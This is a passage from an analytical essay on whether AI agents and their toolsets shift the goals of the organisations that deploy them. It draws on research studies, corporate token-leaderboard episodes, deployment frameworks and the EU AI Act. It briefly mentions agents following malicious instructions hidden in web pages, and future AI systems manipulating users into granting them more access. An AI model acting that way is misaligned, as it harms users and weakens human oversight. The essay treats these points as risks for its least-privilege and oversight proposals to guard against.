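Without a tool, the two scientists choose different proteins. They both choose the familiar protein with the data-reinforcing tool and the novel one with the frontier-expanding tool. Their choices converge although their values stay the same, as in Arthur's model of competing technologies.

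Many of the tools in Hao and colleagues' data are probably data-reinforcing, because they find patterns in large existing datasets. AlphaFold, by contrast, supplied structures that biologists lacked. The benefits office's claims agent is data-reinforcing because it works from case files. An agent that found people who had never claimed benefits would be more like AlphaFold.

AlphaFold could also have broadened research on proteins while narrowing biology as a whole. It was trained on an archive that experimenters had built up over five decades, so it arrived in an area that was already rich in data. It could have drawn biologists away from questions that have nothing to do with protein structure. Hill and Stein would not detect that shift, because they compare proteins only with other proteins.

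### Conflicting results on the same tool

Researchers disagree about how AlphaFold affected experimental work, even on proteins. Sun and colleagues found that the share of novel proteins among newly solved structures had been falling by 1.2 percentage points a year, and that the decline stopped after AlphaFold2's release. The change was concentrated in studies that cited AlphaFold and in proteins for which it had high-confidence predictions.

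Mohnen and Gans (2026), in *How AI Impacts the Quest for Knowledge*, compared about 530,000 proteins by how much of each one AlphaFold2 had predicted with high confidence. For proteins it had predicted with high confidence in full, AlphaFold2's release raised the number of new structures by 41%, and follow-up structures of proteins that experimenters had already solved rose by 64%. The number of proteins solved for the first time did not increase, and those proteins tended to be close relatives of ones already solved.

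These results are partly compatible, since the share of novel proteins could stop falling without AlphaFold causing any rise in first structures. Sun and colleagues mainly compare trends before and after the release, so other changes around 2021 could have affected their result. Mohnen and Gans compare proteins with more and less coverage, but coverage depends partly on how much scientists already knew about a protein, which is difficult to adjust for.

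Hill and Stein's main finding is about a different group of scientists, so neither result contradicts it. Scientists who study what proteins do had lacked structures, and AlphaFold gave them millions. Experimenters, who produce structures, can also use a prediction as an easy starting point for studying a protein they know in more detail. AlphaFold could therefore broaden the choice of topics among scientists who study what proteins do while narrowing it among experimenters.

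Mohnen and Gans also point out that today's experiments become training data for later AI systems. If experimenters stay close to familiar proteins, the next tools may work best on those too, a form of path dependence that would make remote proteins even less attractive.

### New topics and old goals

A scientist can change topic without changing goal. Hill and Stein describe the biochemist Andrea Pauli, who had spent years trying to find out how sperm and egg cells fuse in zebrafish. AlphaFold revealed the structure of Tmem81, a protein whose role in reproduction was unknown. Her team then proposed that it joins two other sperm proteins to recognise a protein on the egg, and confirmed this in experiments. In Hill and Stein's data, this counts as new research on a previously unsolved protein, but Pauli studied it to understand fertilisation, which was already her goal.

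It is harder to classify a geologist who used to study how the first continents formed and now sorts satellite images to publish faster. The geologist may now find the images more interesting, or may care about the continents as much as ever but need a permanent job, in which case the new topic serves a goal they already had. A Hacker News reader quotes James Evans, one of Hao's co-authors, as saying of the narrowing, "It's about the incentives." Even the 24% citation advantage among matched scientists would be a good reason to choose a topic that suits AI.

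Neither of the two main studies recorded what scientists wanted, so their data cannot distinguish these cases. Hill and Stein's result is good evidence for the first premise, that tools make some actions likelier, and it covers thousands of scientists who presumably had many different aims. It does not support the third premise, that people's values change and stay changed. The psychologist Zhicheng Lin, whom Zhao quotes, suggests building larger datasets in fields that have made little use of AI. He means this as a remedy, but it would also help test whether scientists' values had changed. If geologists went back to studying the continents once the data existed, they had only been reallocating their effort.

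There is more reason to suspect that scientific communities have changed what they reward. Castro-Torres and colleagues found that AI-supported papers receive more citations than other papers, but that journals in most fields also retract them at a higher rate. If scientists cite work partly because it uses AI, they have begun to treat a method as a merit in itself, which would be goal displacement. However, they may also cite these papers because they can reuse the methods.

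None of these studies tested how research agents affect the choice of topic. Yong Li, another of Hao's co-authors, told Zhao that autonomous agents capable of scientific creativity could broaden science again. The economist Joshua Gans reached a similar conclusion in two theoretical models from 2025. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) summarises their findings: AI of limited or moderate power encourages incremental research by making familiar work easier, and only sufficiently capable AI leads scientists to pursue more novel work. The actions available to an agent probably matter as well as its capability. An agent that can only search papers and analyse existing datasets will help most where data is plentiful, even if it is very capable. One that can also order laboratory experiments could collect the data that a neglected topic lacks.

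## What organisations have done with AI agents

Companies rarely publish what they chose to work on, but many of the tools programmers build for AI agents are public. In *How are AI agents used?*, Stein (2026) collected 177,436 of these tools to find out what agents can do and which kinds of work they help with. Stein works at the UK AI Security Institute and is not the Stein who studied AlphaFold.

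### What the tools are for

All of these tools use the Model Context Protocol, an open standard for connecting agents to other software. Programmers package one or more tools in a small program called a server. A calendar server might have one tool that reads appointments and another that adds them. Stein searched GitHub and Smithery, a registry of such servers, and found 73,338 candidates. Stein then removed duplicates, projects that no user had starred, and anything that a language model classified as not being a real server, which left 19,388.

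The language model also sorted the tools into three types. Perception tools read data, reasoning tools analyse it, and action tools change something outside the agent, such as a file or a bank balance. Fourteen people with postgraduate degrees in machine learning each checked 100 tools and agreed with the model 81% of the time.

Software development and other IT work accounted for 67% of the tools and 90% of server downloads. Finance, business management and customer service accounted for 18% of the tools but only 5% of downloads. Between November 2024 and February 2026, action tools rose from 27% of downloads to 65%. Much of this growth came from general-purpose tools, such as those that let an agent control a web browser or a whole computer. General-purpose tools of all types rose from 41% of downloads to 50%.

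In the benefits office, an agent with action tools can close claims rather than only look them up. But the growth in action tools doesn't necessarily push deployers harder toward particular goals, because tools that only read data can also influence managers, for example by producing the daily chart of claims closed per caseworker.

Downloads are also a rough measure of use. Stein could find download figures for only 3,854 of the servers, about a fifth, and a download doesn't show that an agent ever used the server. Someone who sets up a coding agent on a fresh virtual machine every morning could add to the count every day. If a server contains ten tools, one download counts as one use of each. The figures leave out tools that companies build for themselves and tools that agents reach over the internet without installing anything. Stein warns that the figures may mostly show what developers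 are trying out, rather than what firms use in routine work.

### Why so much software?

Software accounts for 90% of downloads, but people in computing and mathematical jobs make up only about 1.8% of the world's workforce. Software's share could be this high even if no firm had changed its goals. If agents do steer their deployers, we might also expect firms to do more software work because agents are good at it.

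Much of software's share probably reflects who builds the tools. Programmers write the servers, publish them on sites for programmers and often build what they need themselves. Stein compares several studies that sorted AI use by occupation. Computing and mathematical work made up 92% of tool downloads, but only 52% of the use of Claude through Anthropic's developer interface and 30% of queries to Comet, Perplexity's browser agent. In a survey Stein cites, 69 practitioners said where they deployed agents. Technology came first with 48%, but finance and banking had 44% and corporate services 42%. So software's share depends heavily on whom researchers count. But Comet's users also have different tools from programmers, so the comparison can't separate the effect of the users from the effect of the actions their agents can take.

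The models' strengths must matter too. Models have had a lot of code to learn from, and programmers can often tell within seconds whether a program works.

Neither explanation rules out that agents steer their deployers. A retailer with a good coding agent may start to see its problems as software problems, much as Kaplan's boy with a hammer thinks everything needs hammering. To find out, researchers would have to know what the retailer worked on before it had the agent, but download figures don't identify the firms.

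Agents now also help write tools for other agents. The share of new servers with signs of AI help rose from 6% in January 2025 to 62% in February 2026. Stein looked for signs such as an AI system's name among a project's authors, so the true share is probably higher.

This could increase concentration in software if coding agents mostly produce more tools for coding. But it could also help deployers get around the limits of the tools they buy. The benefits office's agent can't do outreach, but a caseworker might now ask a coding agent to build a tool that books talks at clinics. The action space would then depend more on what the office wanted and less on the wishes of the vendor's earlier customers.

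### Leaderboards for tokens

In 2026, several large technology companies began to treat AI use as an achievement in itself, measured in tokens, the short pieces of text that a language model processes. In *The Pulse*, a newsletter for software engineers, Gergely describes a leaderboard that a Meta employee built from company data. It covered more than 85,000 people, listed the top 250 and awarded titles such as "Token Legend". Meta's staff used 60.2 trillion tokens in 30 days, which would have cost $900 million at Anthropic's list prices, though Meta presumably paid much less.

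Some of this use was pointless. An engineer at Microsoft, which had a similar ranking, told Gergely that they asked AI questions the documentation already answered and had it prototype features they never meant to build, because they were afraid of seeming to use too little AI. Salesforce showed its engineers a minimum expected spend, and some of them met it by ordering software unrelated to their work.

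Amazon wanted more than 80% of its developers to use AI every week, according to The Decoder's *Amazon kills internal AI leaderboard after employees gamed it with pointless tasks*. Employees had built a ranking called KiroRank. Amazon then introduced MeshClaw, a tool for creating agents that can act in workplace software. Ars Technica's *Amazon employees are "tokenmaxxing" due to pressure to use AI tools* (2026) reports that some employees said colleagues were using MeshClaw to consume more tokens by automating unnecessary activity. Amazon told staff that token counts would not affect their performance reviews, but Roytburg's *‘That doesn’t sound very healthy’* (2026) reports that several employees thought managers were watching the counts anyway.

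Meta's employees lost their leaderboard within days of the first press report. Amazon closed KiroRank on 29 May, about two weeks after the Financial Times wrote about the pointless tasks. Amazon told Fortune (2026) that KiroRank was only a test version that some employees used, and that the company discourages measuring developers' productivity by how many tokens they use.

### Had using AI become a goal?

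This looks like goal displacement. Companies adopted AI to get more or better work done, but tokens were easy to count, so staff used more of them even when this slowed their work. The log of token use seems to have influenced staff more than anything the agents could do. The equivalent at the benefits office would be a target for how often caseworkers consult the agent, whether or not the caseworkers decide any claims.

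However, the Microsoft engineer wanted to keep their job and didn't come to value tokens for their own sake. The engineer responded to a badly chosen measure much as Holmstrom and Milgrom's theory predicts, and would presumably go back to reading the documentation if the dashboards disappeared.

The managers' values are harder to determine. Gil Luria, an analyst at the brokerage D.A. Davidson, told Roytburg that most people won't try something new without an incentive, so a usage target could have been a sensible way to get them started. Meta's chief technology officer, Andrew Bosworth, defended heavy spending by saying that his best engineer had become five to ten times more productive. Even if his estimate was too generous, he was still treating tokens as a means to productivity.

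Amazon, Microsoft and Meta have also invested heavily in AI, so they had reasons to want more AI use even if it had been hard to count. The rising value of Anthropic had recently made up nearly half of Amazon's profits. One engineer at Meta suspected that the company wanted records of its employees' AI use to train its next coding model. If that was true, the leaderboard measured something Meta already wanted, and the company's goals had not changed.

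The quick reversal also counts against the third premise, which requires a lasting change. In October, Amazon told engineers in new guidelines not to mistake tokens for value (Tom's Hardware, *Amazon tells engineers to stop ‘tokenmaxxing’ to look productive*). *Amazon rewrites its software engineering playbook* (Bishop, 2026) reports that the guidelines stress results for customers.

But companies didn't abandon the numbers altogether. *Amazon admits AI metrics are flawed but says they still count* (Tilo, 2026) explains that Amazon still sees some value in them. *The tokenmaxxing hype didn’t last long* (LeadDev, 2026) reports a survey in which 58% of respondents said their organisation measured AI's impact by token use, although 57% thought this failed to capture its real value. Shopify had a leaderboard in 2025 but renamed it a "usage dashboard" to discourage competition. Its head of engineering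 also asks the biggest spenders what they are working on, which would make pointless use embarrassing.

Cost probably helped end the craze. Rogelberg (2026) reports in *Cognition CEO says tech companies got ‘carried away’ with token leaderboards* that Uber used up its 2026 AI budget in four months and then limited each employee to $1,500 a month. Meta and AT&T also introduced limits, according to Constantin (2026) in *Tokenminimizing*. It is therefore unclear whether the companies cut back because they remembered what they wanted AI for or only because they were running short of money.

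A drift away from outreach at the benefits office could easily last longer than the leaderboards did, because wasted tokens show up on a company's bill, while the office would get no bill for the families it stopped visiting.

### A quota at a medical-device company

*When Less Is More* (Gong, Hou and colleagues, 2026), a study of a large medical-device company in China, provides the best evidence on usage targets. In March 2025 the company gave about 5,000 employees a chat assistant that could search internal documents. Only 14.8% of them tried it in the first month. The chief executive's office then required everyone to submit at least 200 queries a month, with a fine for people who repeatedly fell short.

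By the end of June, 59% of employees had used the assistant at least once. But 95% of active users' monthly totals were 220 queries or fewer, and 31% of queries were repeats or unrelated to work. Many people also left their queries until the last days of the month.

Headquarters halved the target in July after branches complained that it took too much time. Some branches treated the memo announcing the change as a rule, and others treated it as a guideline. Nineteen branches switched immediately and others followed later, while 15 still enforced the old target in December. Gong and colleagues could therefore compare employees under both targets in the same months.

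The lower target reduced queries by about 29 a month per employee, and about 90% of the drop was in repeated or off-task queries. Sales staff sold 7% more, possibly because they no longer spent time making queries just to meet the target, though the sales figures covered only eight branches.

This is a partial version of the withdrawal test. When the pressure eased, employees mostly stopped making useless queries, which suggests that they had been responding to the fine rather than learning to value the assistant for its own sake. The 15 branches that kept the old target could be a small example of people continuing to use a measure after it has stopped serving its purpose. But some branches were waiting for written instructions, so we can't infer that their managers had become attached to the number 200.

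After a month, more than five in six employees had not asked the assistant any questions, which is a reason not to assume that a new tool will attract people by itself. However, the assistant answered questions and was not an agent, and the study tracked queries and sales rather than what managers wanted.

### How organisations choose tasks for agents

Usage targets don't specify what people should use AI for. Dayos, the automation company in the first section, decided this by scoring each type of IT ticket for risk. Few researchers have observed other organisations making this decision.

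In *Design Affordances of Generative AI in Routines*, Juell-Skielse, Askenas and Hjalmarsson Jordanius (2025) studied four cases in different industries through focus groups, interviews, documents and observation. They found four paths by which developers came to understand what generative AI could do, and the path taken influenced how developers built the technology into the organisation's routines. Two benefits offices could therefore start with the same model and end up with different agents if their developers learned different things about it.

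If so, a tool starts to influence an organisation before most of the staff have used it. But Juell-Skielse and colleagues studied the design of routines and left their later use to future research, so their study doesn't show whether the organisations went on to pursue different goals.

Many deployers also restrict how much their agents can do without human intervention. In a survey cited by Stein, 68% did so, typically allowing no more than ten steps before a person had to intervene. The limit is a reasonable precaution against mistakes, and it also favours short tasks. An agent might close a claim in ten steps, but it could hardly organise a month of visits to community groups.

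Organisations often don't direct how employees use the time that AI saves. The Boston Consulting Group surveyed nearly 12,000 frontline employees in 2026, and Rogelberg reports that 42% said regular AI use saved them about a day a week. Two-thirds of respondents had received little or no guidance on how to use the time they saved, and half were not spending it on other strategic projects. If nobody at the benefits office tells caseworkers to spend their spare day at the food bank, they will probably spend it on whatever is next in the agent's queue. The office's priorities would then drift without anyone deciding to change them, although a survey of employees can't show whether their managers' priorities have changed.

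### Are firms moving toward work they can check?

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, see a "growing chasm" between AI's rapid progress on tasks where success is easy to verify and its performance on open-ended tasks. When they tested whether leading agents could do open-ended AI research, expert reviewers rejected the agents' papers.

If this gap keeps growing, checkable work will become cheaper relative to other work, as claims did relative to outreach. A supervisor can check a decision on a claim against the rules, but can't easily check whether a conversation at a clinic led someone to trust the office. As in the model, lower costs alone don't determine where the office will put its effort. Kapoor and colleagues describe what AI does well, which doesn't show whether firms' goals have changed.

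A company can choose a better measure without looking beyond its logs, as YouTube did when it moved from views to watch time. The Decoder reports that Amazon, instead of counting tokens, now tracks "normalized deployments", meaning AI-generated code that is useful. Ankit Jain, the founder of The Hangar, told LeadDev that companies should track measures such as how often AI-assisted changes cause faults and how often engineers have to rewrite AI's work. These are much better measures than token counts, but they still cover only work that leaves a record in a software system. Jain also points out that engineers spend much of their time deciding what to build and helping colleagues who are stuck, and little of that appears in a token count.

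As the share of Claude Code sessions spent fixing broken code fell, people used the agent more for documents and data analysis, which usually have no automatic test to pass. This is some evidence against a general shift toward work that can be checked automatically, at least among people who already use a coding agent.

How companies judge success could still favour code. Anthropic counts a session as a "verified success" only if it has firm evidence, such as passing tests, saved code changes or the user's explicit approval. This rule is sensible for research, but a company that used it to decide which departments deserved more agents might favour programmers over policy writers, even if both groups found the agents equally useful.

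### When an agent widens the work

An agent can also make a previously impractical goal achievable, as Dewey would have expected. In one of Anthropic's examples, a lawyer builds a script to flag missing clauses across a folder of contracts. A small firm that used to check a sample of its contracts could then aim to check them all.

Such cases may be fairly common. People in software jobs had verified success in 34% of sessions that produced code, and people in other occupations in 29%. Managers, salespeople and lawyers were among the fastest-growing groups of users outside software. So the agent helped many people do work they might once have had to hand to a programmer or leave undone.

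According to *Amazon HR chief wrote 100,000 lines of code after cutting 30,000 jobs* (Rijo, 2026), Amazon's head of human resources wrote 100,000 lines of code, and an internal building contest drew more than 1,500 employees in a few weeks. This clearly widened what those employees did, but its effect on the human resources department's goals is less clear. The staff may finally have been able to fix problems they had complained about for years. Or they may have started to look for problems that software could fix, and spent less time talking to employees.

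Nobody appears to have published a study that recorded an organisation's goals before and after it adopted an agent. The medical-device company shows that such a study would be feasible, since it had dozens of similar branches, a log of every query and, for some staff, monthly sales. If researchers had also collected each branch's targets and budgets from before March 2025, they could have looked for changes in what the branches rewarded. But every branch got the assistant on the same day, so a study of agents would also need a staggered roll-out.

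## Choosing what an agent may do

A deployer that has to choose an agent's tools this month, before such a study is available, can still work out which precautions make sense under each reading of the thesis. On the weak reading, tools change what some deployers do, but nobody knows beforehand which deployers, so the sensible response is to watch for drift and correct it. On the middle reading, tools shift deployers' operative goals in the same direction even when their intents differ. An office could then predict the direction from the list of tools before it had any data of its own, and the southern office's commitment to outreach would be no reason to skip precautions. The vendor's choices would also matter more, since fifty offices with the same agent would all shift the same way.

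Most guidance on agents has a different aim, which is to limit the harm an agent can do.

### Limiting harm and limiting steering

Harm here means things like a wrong rejection, a leaked file or a payment to the wrong account. Steering means that an agent's tools shift what its deployer pursues, even if the agent makes no mistakes.

The two aims often call for the same choices. Both are reasons to leave out tools that nobody needs. If the benefits office gives its agent a payment tool and never uses it, the office takes on a risk and gains nothing, and someone may eventually look for a use for the tool. They are also reasons to prefer actions that staff can undo and to record who gave the agent each tool and why.

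Limiting the damage an agent can do conflicts with having it support both of the office's goals. An agent that handles only claims can do fairly few kinds of damage, but it makes only one of the two goals easier to pursue. If the office adds a web browser, an email account and access to all the office's records, the agent can help with outreach too, but it can also write to the wrong people, reveal addresses or follow malicious instructions hidden in a web page.

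A small extension of the earlier model shows what matters for steering. Suppose the agent makes an hour of claims work a times as productive and an hour of outreach b times as productive. The earlier formula covered only the case where b is 1. The general version is:

claims hours / outreach hours = (w/(1−w))^s × (a/b)^(s−1)

Only the ratio of the two gains affects how the office divides its time. If a and b are equal, staff split their hours as they would with no agent, whatever the value of s. The number of tools is therefore a poor measure of how much an agent steers the office. An agent with forty tools for claims and none for outreach steers it more than an agent with one good tool for each. The two aims conflict only if the tools that would even out the gains are also dangerous.

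### Removing what the task does not need

Stix and colleagues want to prevent loss of control over AI systems, which in their account ranges from a nuisance to human extinction. Because researchers still understand too little about what makes a system likely to cause such events, they concentrate on the things around it that people can change. Their method has three parts:

1. Examine the deployment context. The deployer asks what the system is for, where it will run, whether the setting is high-stakes, and whether a failure could spread to connected systems.
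2. Examine each affordance. The deployer asks whether the intended task requires it, lists every action it could make possible and what might go wrong, and then restricts it as far as is feasible.
3. Set permissions. The deployer grants the minimum that the task requires, which security engineers call the principle of least privilege, and weighs the benefits of anything wider against the loss of human oversight.

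They add that deployers should allow for future systems that manipulate poorly informed users into granting them more.

If the benefits office describes the task as deciding incoming claims, the agent needs to read files, write to claimants and close cases. At the second step, the office would leave out a map of the streets where few people claim, even if nobody thought the map dangerous, because the agent can decide claims without it. If the task description also included finding people who have never claimed, the office would keep the map at that step.

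The method therefore assumes that someone has already defined the task well. This is reasonable for preventing disasters, but if the thesis is right, the task description may itself drift. Suppose outreach drops out of the description after two years because the agent does so little of it. A careful security reviewer would then remove the remaining outreach tools, and each review could further narrow what the agent can do.

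### Separate levels for reach and independence

Safin and Balta (2026), in *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI*, deal with regulated work such as public administration. By "agency" they mean what an agent can perceive and affect, which is close to its action space but also includes the information it can see. They set agency and autonomy separately, each at one of five levels:

| Level | Agency | Autonomy |
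|---|---|---|
| 1 | Works only on material that someone supplies | A person commands each sub-task |
| 2 | Uses safe internal tools, such as a form checker | A person and the agent work back and forth |
| 3 | Reads outside sources but changes nothing | The agent leads the planning and confirms its direction with a person |
| 4 | Makes changes that are easy to undo, such as a draft case note | The agent acts, but waits for approval before consequential actions |
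| 5 | Makes changes that are costly to undo, such as a payment | The agent acts alone while a person monitors |

The designer places a planned deployment on both scales, checks whether the combination is acceptable under the law and the organisation's rules, and adjusts the deployment if it isn't. Safin and Balta argue that the two scales are linked in practice. An agent with more autonomy gives people fewer chances to correct its errors, so its reach should be smaller. An agent that scans new legislation and posts summaries could run almost unsupervised, while one that updates official records might be acceptable only if a person triggers every step. Safin and Balta draw this trade-off as a set of curves but give no formula.

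One proposal lists six tactics for changing a deployment's autonomy or agency. Three of them change autonomy. A checkpoint is a fixed pause for human review, while in an escalation the agent stops when it reaches the limit of what it can do reliably. Delegating a step to another agent instead of a person raises autonomy. The other three change agency by choosing the agent's tools, limiting how it can use them, and staging its changes to records.

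Safin and Balta also point out that whether an action is reversible depends on the action, not on who approved it. Even when a supervisor has approved a rejection, the family still has to appeal to reverse it.

In this scheme, a new tool increases agency only if it lets the agent do more for the task at hand. The street map doesn't help the agent decide claims, so adding or removing it would leave the agent at the same level, but it would still change the managers' options. Like Stix and colleagues, Safin and Balta take the task as given, so an agent's tools could steer its deployer a good deal without changing either level.

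The autonomy setting can contribute to steering, because every approval takes somebody's time. If a caseworker must approve each invitation to a talk but nobody must approve each closed claim, the gap between a and b widens. The office might have good reasons for both rules, but it should account for the staff time that approvals add to outreach.

### Starting from the organisation's objectives

Of the three methods, the one that takes goals most seriously comes from Cuneo, Chun and Khanna (2026), in *AI-GRACE*. The name stands for agentic intelligence, governance, risk, assurance, controls and evidence, and the work goes roughly in that order:

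1. Under governance, the organisation writes a charter for the proposed use. It states the intended outcomes, measurable conditions for success, who is affected, who is accountable and what the agent must not do. It also names a credible alternative, such as ordinary automation or a service run by people. A separate record lists legal duties and other commitments.
2. Under risk, the team lists what could defeat those outcomes in seven areas. One of them, "mission and value", covers poor adoption and costs that exceed the benefits.
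3. For each objective, duty or serious risk, the team derives what it must demonstrate before launch (assurance), what software must enforce during operation (controls) and what records it must keep (evidence).
4. The team compares these requirements with what the organisation already has, and rates each capability as sufficient, partially sufficient, absent or not yet demonstrated.
5. If the case is good enough, someone authorises an operating envelope. This sets out the permitted actions, accounts, spending and duration, and the conditions for stopping the agent. A score from 0 to 4 summarises how independently the agent may act.

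Cuneo and colleagues illustrate the method with a fictional bank that wants an assistant to explain bills and arrange payments. A request to explain and pay an electricity bill counts as complete only if the explanation is correct and the payment the client approved has gone through. It doesn't count if the payment is still pending or if an error leads to a second call. The assistant must also resolve requests at least as well as the existing service, with fewer interactions and at no higher total cost per resolved request. At the end of the exercise, the bank may build and test the assistant but not yet deploy it.

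The benefits office could define success strictly, counting a claim as closed only when the decision was right and the claimant didn't have to call back. The daily total would then be a better measure of what the office wants from its claims work, but it still wouldn't measure outreach.

The charter covers one use of an agent and needn't mention the organisation's other goals. The office could write an excellent charter for claims that leaves out the families who never apply. The list of risks covers what might stop the agent from succeeding at claims, but has no obvious place for how its success might affect outreach.

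Cuneo and colleagues expect goals to change. If the bank wanted its assistant to manage investments, the bank would need an updated charter and separate authorisation. They also list events that should lead to a reassessment, including changes in the agent's behaviour, cost, data, tools, scale or obligations. Strategic commitments count as obligations, so a published decision to end outreach would probably trigger one. A budget that cut the outreach team a little each year might not, because nobody would have recorded a change, and the method works best when somebody notices that a goal is changing and decides whether it should.

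According to the paper, nobody has yet validated it empirically. The bank example illustrates the reasoning but doesn't show that organisations that follow it make better decisions.

### Five measures aimed at steering

Deployers can add measures to these methods to protect goals outside the agent's task. Five such measures look worthwhile, though the evidence for most of them is indirect.

The easiest measure is to write down the organisation's goals before anyone looks at products. This addresses reverse adaptation, because managers who have used an agent for two years may not remember what they wanted before it. Copying the mission statement would not help, since official goals leave out the trade-offs. The southern office might record that it would give up twenty closed claims to reach one new family, how firmly its managers hold that view, and which of them disagree. The director could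 later compare that figure with the budget. Of the three methods, AI-GRACE's charter comes closest to this measure, but it has not yet been tested.

The office also needs to measure the goals that its agent doesn't serve. Otherwise the director's only new information each day will be the agent's log, and the office could come to judge its whole job by the number of claims closed. The office could telephone 200 low-income households every quarter and ask whether they have heard of the benefit. If 30% had, the margin of error would be about six percentage points, so the survey would detect a large drop in awareness but miss small changes. YouTube's surveys show that a company can measure something its logs lack and then change what it pursues, although one company's history isn't a controlled test. Holmstrom and Milgrom's theory suggests not tying anyone's pay to a measure this noisy.

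Requiring explicit instructions has the best experimental support. When Köbis and colleagues randomly assigned people to different interfaces, those who had to write explicit rules cheated much less than those who set a dial. The measure addresses vagueness, which lets managers get a result without admitting that they asked for it. In the benefits office, "clear the backlog" would become rules about how long to wait for a missing tenancy agreement and how many reminders to send before closing a case. An outsider could read these rules and object to them. But the experiment measured individual cheating, so it doesn't show whether explicit rules keep an organisation's goals stable. Requiring explicit rules may also favour claims slightly, because it's easier to write rules for a decision on a claim than for a conversation at a food bank.

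Scheduled reviews can catch gradual drift in which no single step looks wrong. In the model, the southern office passed the point of no return during its second year with the agent, so an annual review could have caught the change in time, but a review every two years would have come too late. Letting the agent's permissions expire unless somebody renews them would be safer still, and the time limit in AI-GRACE's operating envelope would allow this. The old quota at the Chinese medical-device company, which some branches never dropped, might have gone out of use sooner if it had been given an end date. In the model, a review pulls the office back towards its old goals only by assumption. Real managers whose views had already changed might look at the figures and approve them, so the reviewers need the goals that the office wrote down at the start, and should include some outreach workers.

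Finally, the deployer can reduce lock-in by making the agent easy to remove. Renting it by the month is easy to arrange, but the office should also be able to create a task without a case number, export its records, and keep enough outreach staff to stay in touch with the clinics. The experiment on X's feed suggests that an agent's effects may persist after it is removed, because people kept following the accounts they had found through the algorithm after the researchers turned it off. Spare staff cost money every month, and a finance ministry will probably see them as waste. Running the office without the agent for a week each year could help justify them. It would show what removal would involve, and whether managers went back to their old priorities or waited for the agent to return.

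An office that can do only two of these should probably write down its goals and measure outreach, because a review would have little to assess without them.

### Two tool sets for the benefits office

Suppose a vendor offers the office the agent with either of two sets of tools. The claims set covers only incoming claims. The mixed set adds a map of claims by street, a calendar shared with clinics, and a tool that drafts invitations to talks. With the mixed set, each visit still takes an afternoon, but staff spend less time arranging visits and go to places where more people are missing out, so assume an hour of outreach achieves twice as much.

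The table gives the model's results for the southern office, with a weight of 0.4 on claims, s = 2 and 100 staff hours a week. One unit of work is still what a staff hour produced before the agent was deployed.

| | No agent | Claims set | Mixed set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gain per hour, claims / outreach | 1 / 1 | 4 / 1 | 4 / 2 |
| Hours on claims | 31 | 64 | 47 |
| Hours on outreach | 69 | 36 | 53 |
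| Claims work done | 31 | 256 | 188 |
| Outreach done | 69 | 36 | 106 |

Outreach falls by almost half with the claims set. With the mixed set it rises by about half, even though staff spend fewer hours on it than they did before they had an agent. The office completes about a quarter less claims work with the mixed set than with the claims set, but still six times as much as it did without an agent.

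The northern office, which gives claims a weight of 0.8, would do about 6 units of outreach a week with no agent, 1.5 with the claims set and 6 with the mixed set. Claims remain its main work in all three cases. A general set of tools, such as the mixed set, need not impose one office's priorities on another, and here it changes the northern office's small outreach programme less than the narrower claims set does.

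The mixed set does create new risks. On a street with few residents, the map could reveal which household hasn't claimed. The agent could double-book a clinic, or draft an invitation that promises money to people who don't qualify. The office can deal with most of these risks through permissions. The map would show only areas with at least fifty households, bookings would stay provisional until the clinic confirmed them, and a person would send every invitation.

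On Safin and Balta's scale, the map is at level 3 because it only reads data, and the bookings and drafts are at level 4 because staff can undo them. Closing a case is at level 5 because a family has to appeal against a wrong rejection. Both sets include closing cases, so the narrower set already contains the most dangerous action, and the tools the office adds to help outreach are less dangerous. Limiting harm and limiting steering therefore conflict less here than you might expect from the number of tools. They would conflict much more if the office tried to help outreach with a browser agent that could email anyone in the city.

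Better tools don't solve the whole problem. If the office's weights follow its staff's hours, the tipping point for the mixed set is a weight of about 0.33. The southern office's weight is 0.4, so it would still drift towards claims, only more slowly. Tools alone would prevent this only if the agent made outreach about 2.7 times as productive, which seems unlikely when so much of the work is sitting and talking to people. The office would also need a protected budget or a firm annual review.

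All these figures depend on invented gains. A real office would have to measure the gains in a pilot, and should time its outreach work as carefully as its claims work.

### If every action space steers

Someone might object that trying to avoid steering is pointless, because every set of tools makes some things easier than others and a deployer can only swap one kind of steering for another. The mixed set, for example, favours claims and outreach over training new caseworkers, and a set that helped with training would leave out something else. Even an office with no agent has filing systems and forms that favour some work.

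The premise is correct, since nobody can build an agent that is neutral between all the goals an organisation might have, although one can be neutral between two named goals if a equals b. But that doesn't make the choice unimportant. In the southern office, the claims set takes 33 hours a week away from outreach and the mixed set takes 16. It would be odd to treat them as equivalent because neither figure is zero.

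A deployer also doesn't need neutral tools. The southern office wants to put outreach first, so if it deliberately buys tools that make outreach easier, it is using them to pursue a goal it already had. All tool sets steer, but an office can still compare them using the earlier test for a harmful change of ends, by asking whether the people responsible would endorse the result once they knew how it came about.

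This reply answers only part of the objection. The example has a mixed set only because someone thought of outreach when the office was drawing up its requirements. A goal that no one involved cares about will get no tool, no measure and no line in the charter. The methods above can correct for that only if the office brings in other people, such as outreach workers and the community groups they visit, before it signs a contract.

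### Intended purpose in the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act currently defines a system's "intended purpose" as the use for which the provider intends it, as stated in the provider's instructions, sales material and technical documents (Osborne Clarke, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026, a law firm's marked-up copy of the Act). The provider, not the deployer, sets this purpose, and it describes what the system is for. The benefits office could therefore abandon outreach altogether without changing its agent's intended purpose.

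Under the Act, the concept helps determine whether a system is high-risk. Annex III lists high-risk uses, including deciding whether people qualify for essential public benefits, so the claims agent would very likely be high-risk from the start. The office couldn't avoid this by giving the agent less autonomy. The law firm Arthur Cox reports that, under the Commission's draft guidelines, human involvement doesn't affect the classification.

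The Act does address one kind of drift, into high-risk uses. Under AI Act Service Desk's *Article 25*, the official text as amended in July 2026, a deployer that makes a system high-risk by changing its intended purpose becomes its provider, with all of a provider's obligations.

CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), from a Brussels think tank, describes a company that gives every employee a general-purpose assistant. Staff in human resources use it to summarise CVs, and some go on to compare candidates with it. Choosing whom to hire is a high-risk use, but it's unclear when the company has changed the assistant's purpose. CERRE warns that a low threshold for such a change would turn many ordinary deployers into providers. The difficulty is real, although companies with an interest in where the threshold falls, including Apple and Microsoft, gave support or input to the paper's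 series.

Agents make this worse because, once a company connects an agent to its internal systems, the agent may contribute to high-risk work that nobody assigned to it. CERRE considers Article 25 poorly suited to such cases, because the rule was written on the assumption that somebody chose the new purpose. The goals of the managers in the benefits office would change in a similar way, without any of them choosing to care less about outreach.

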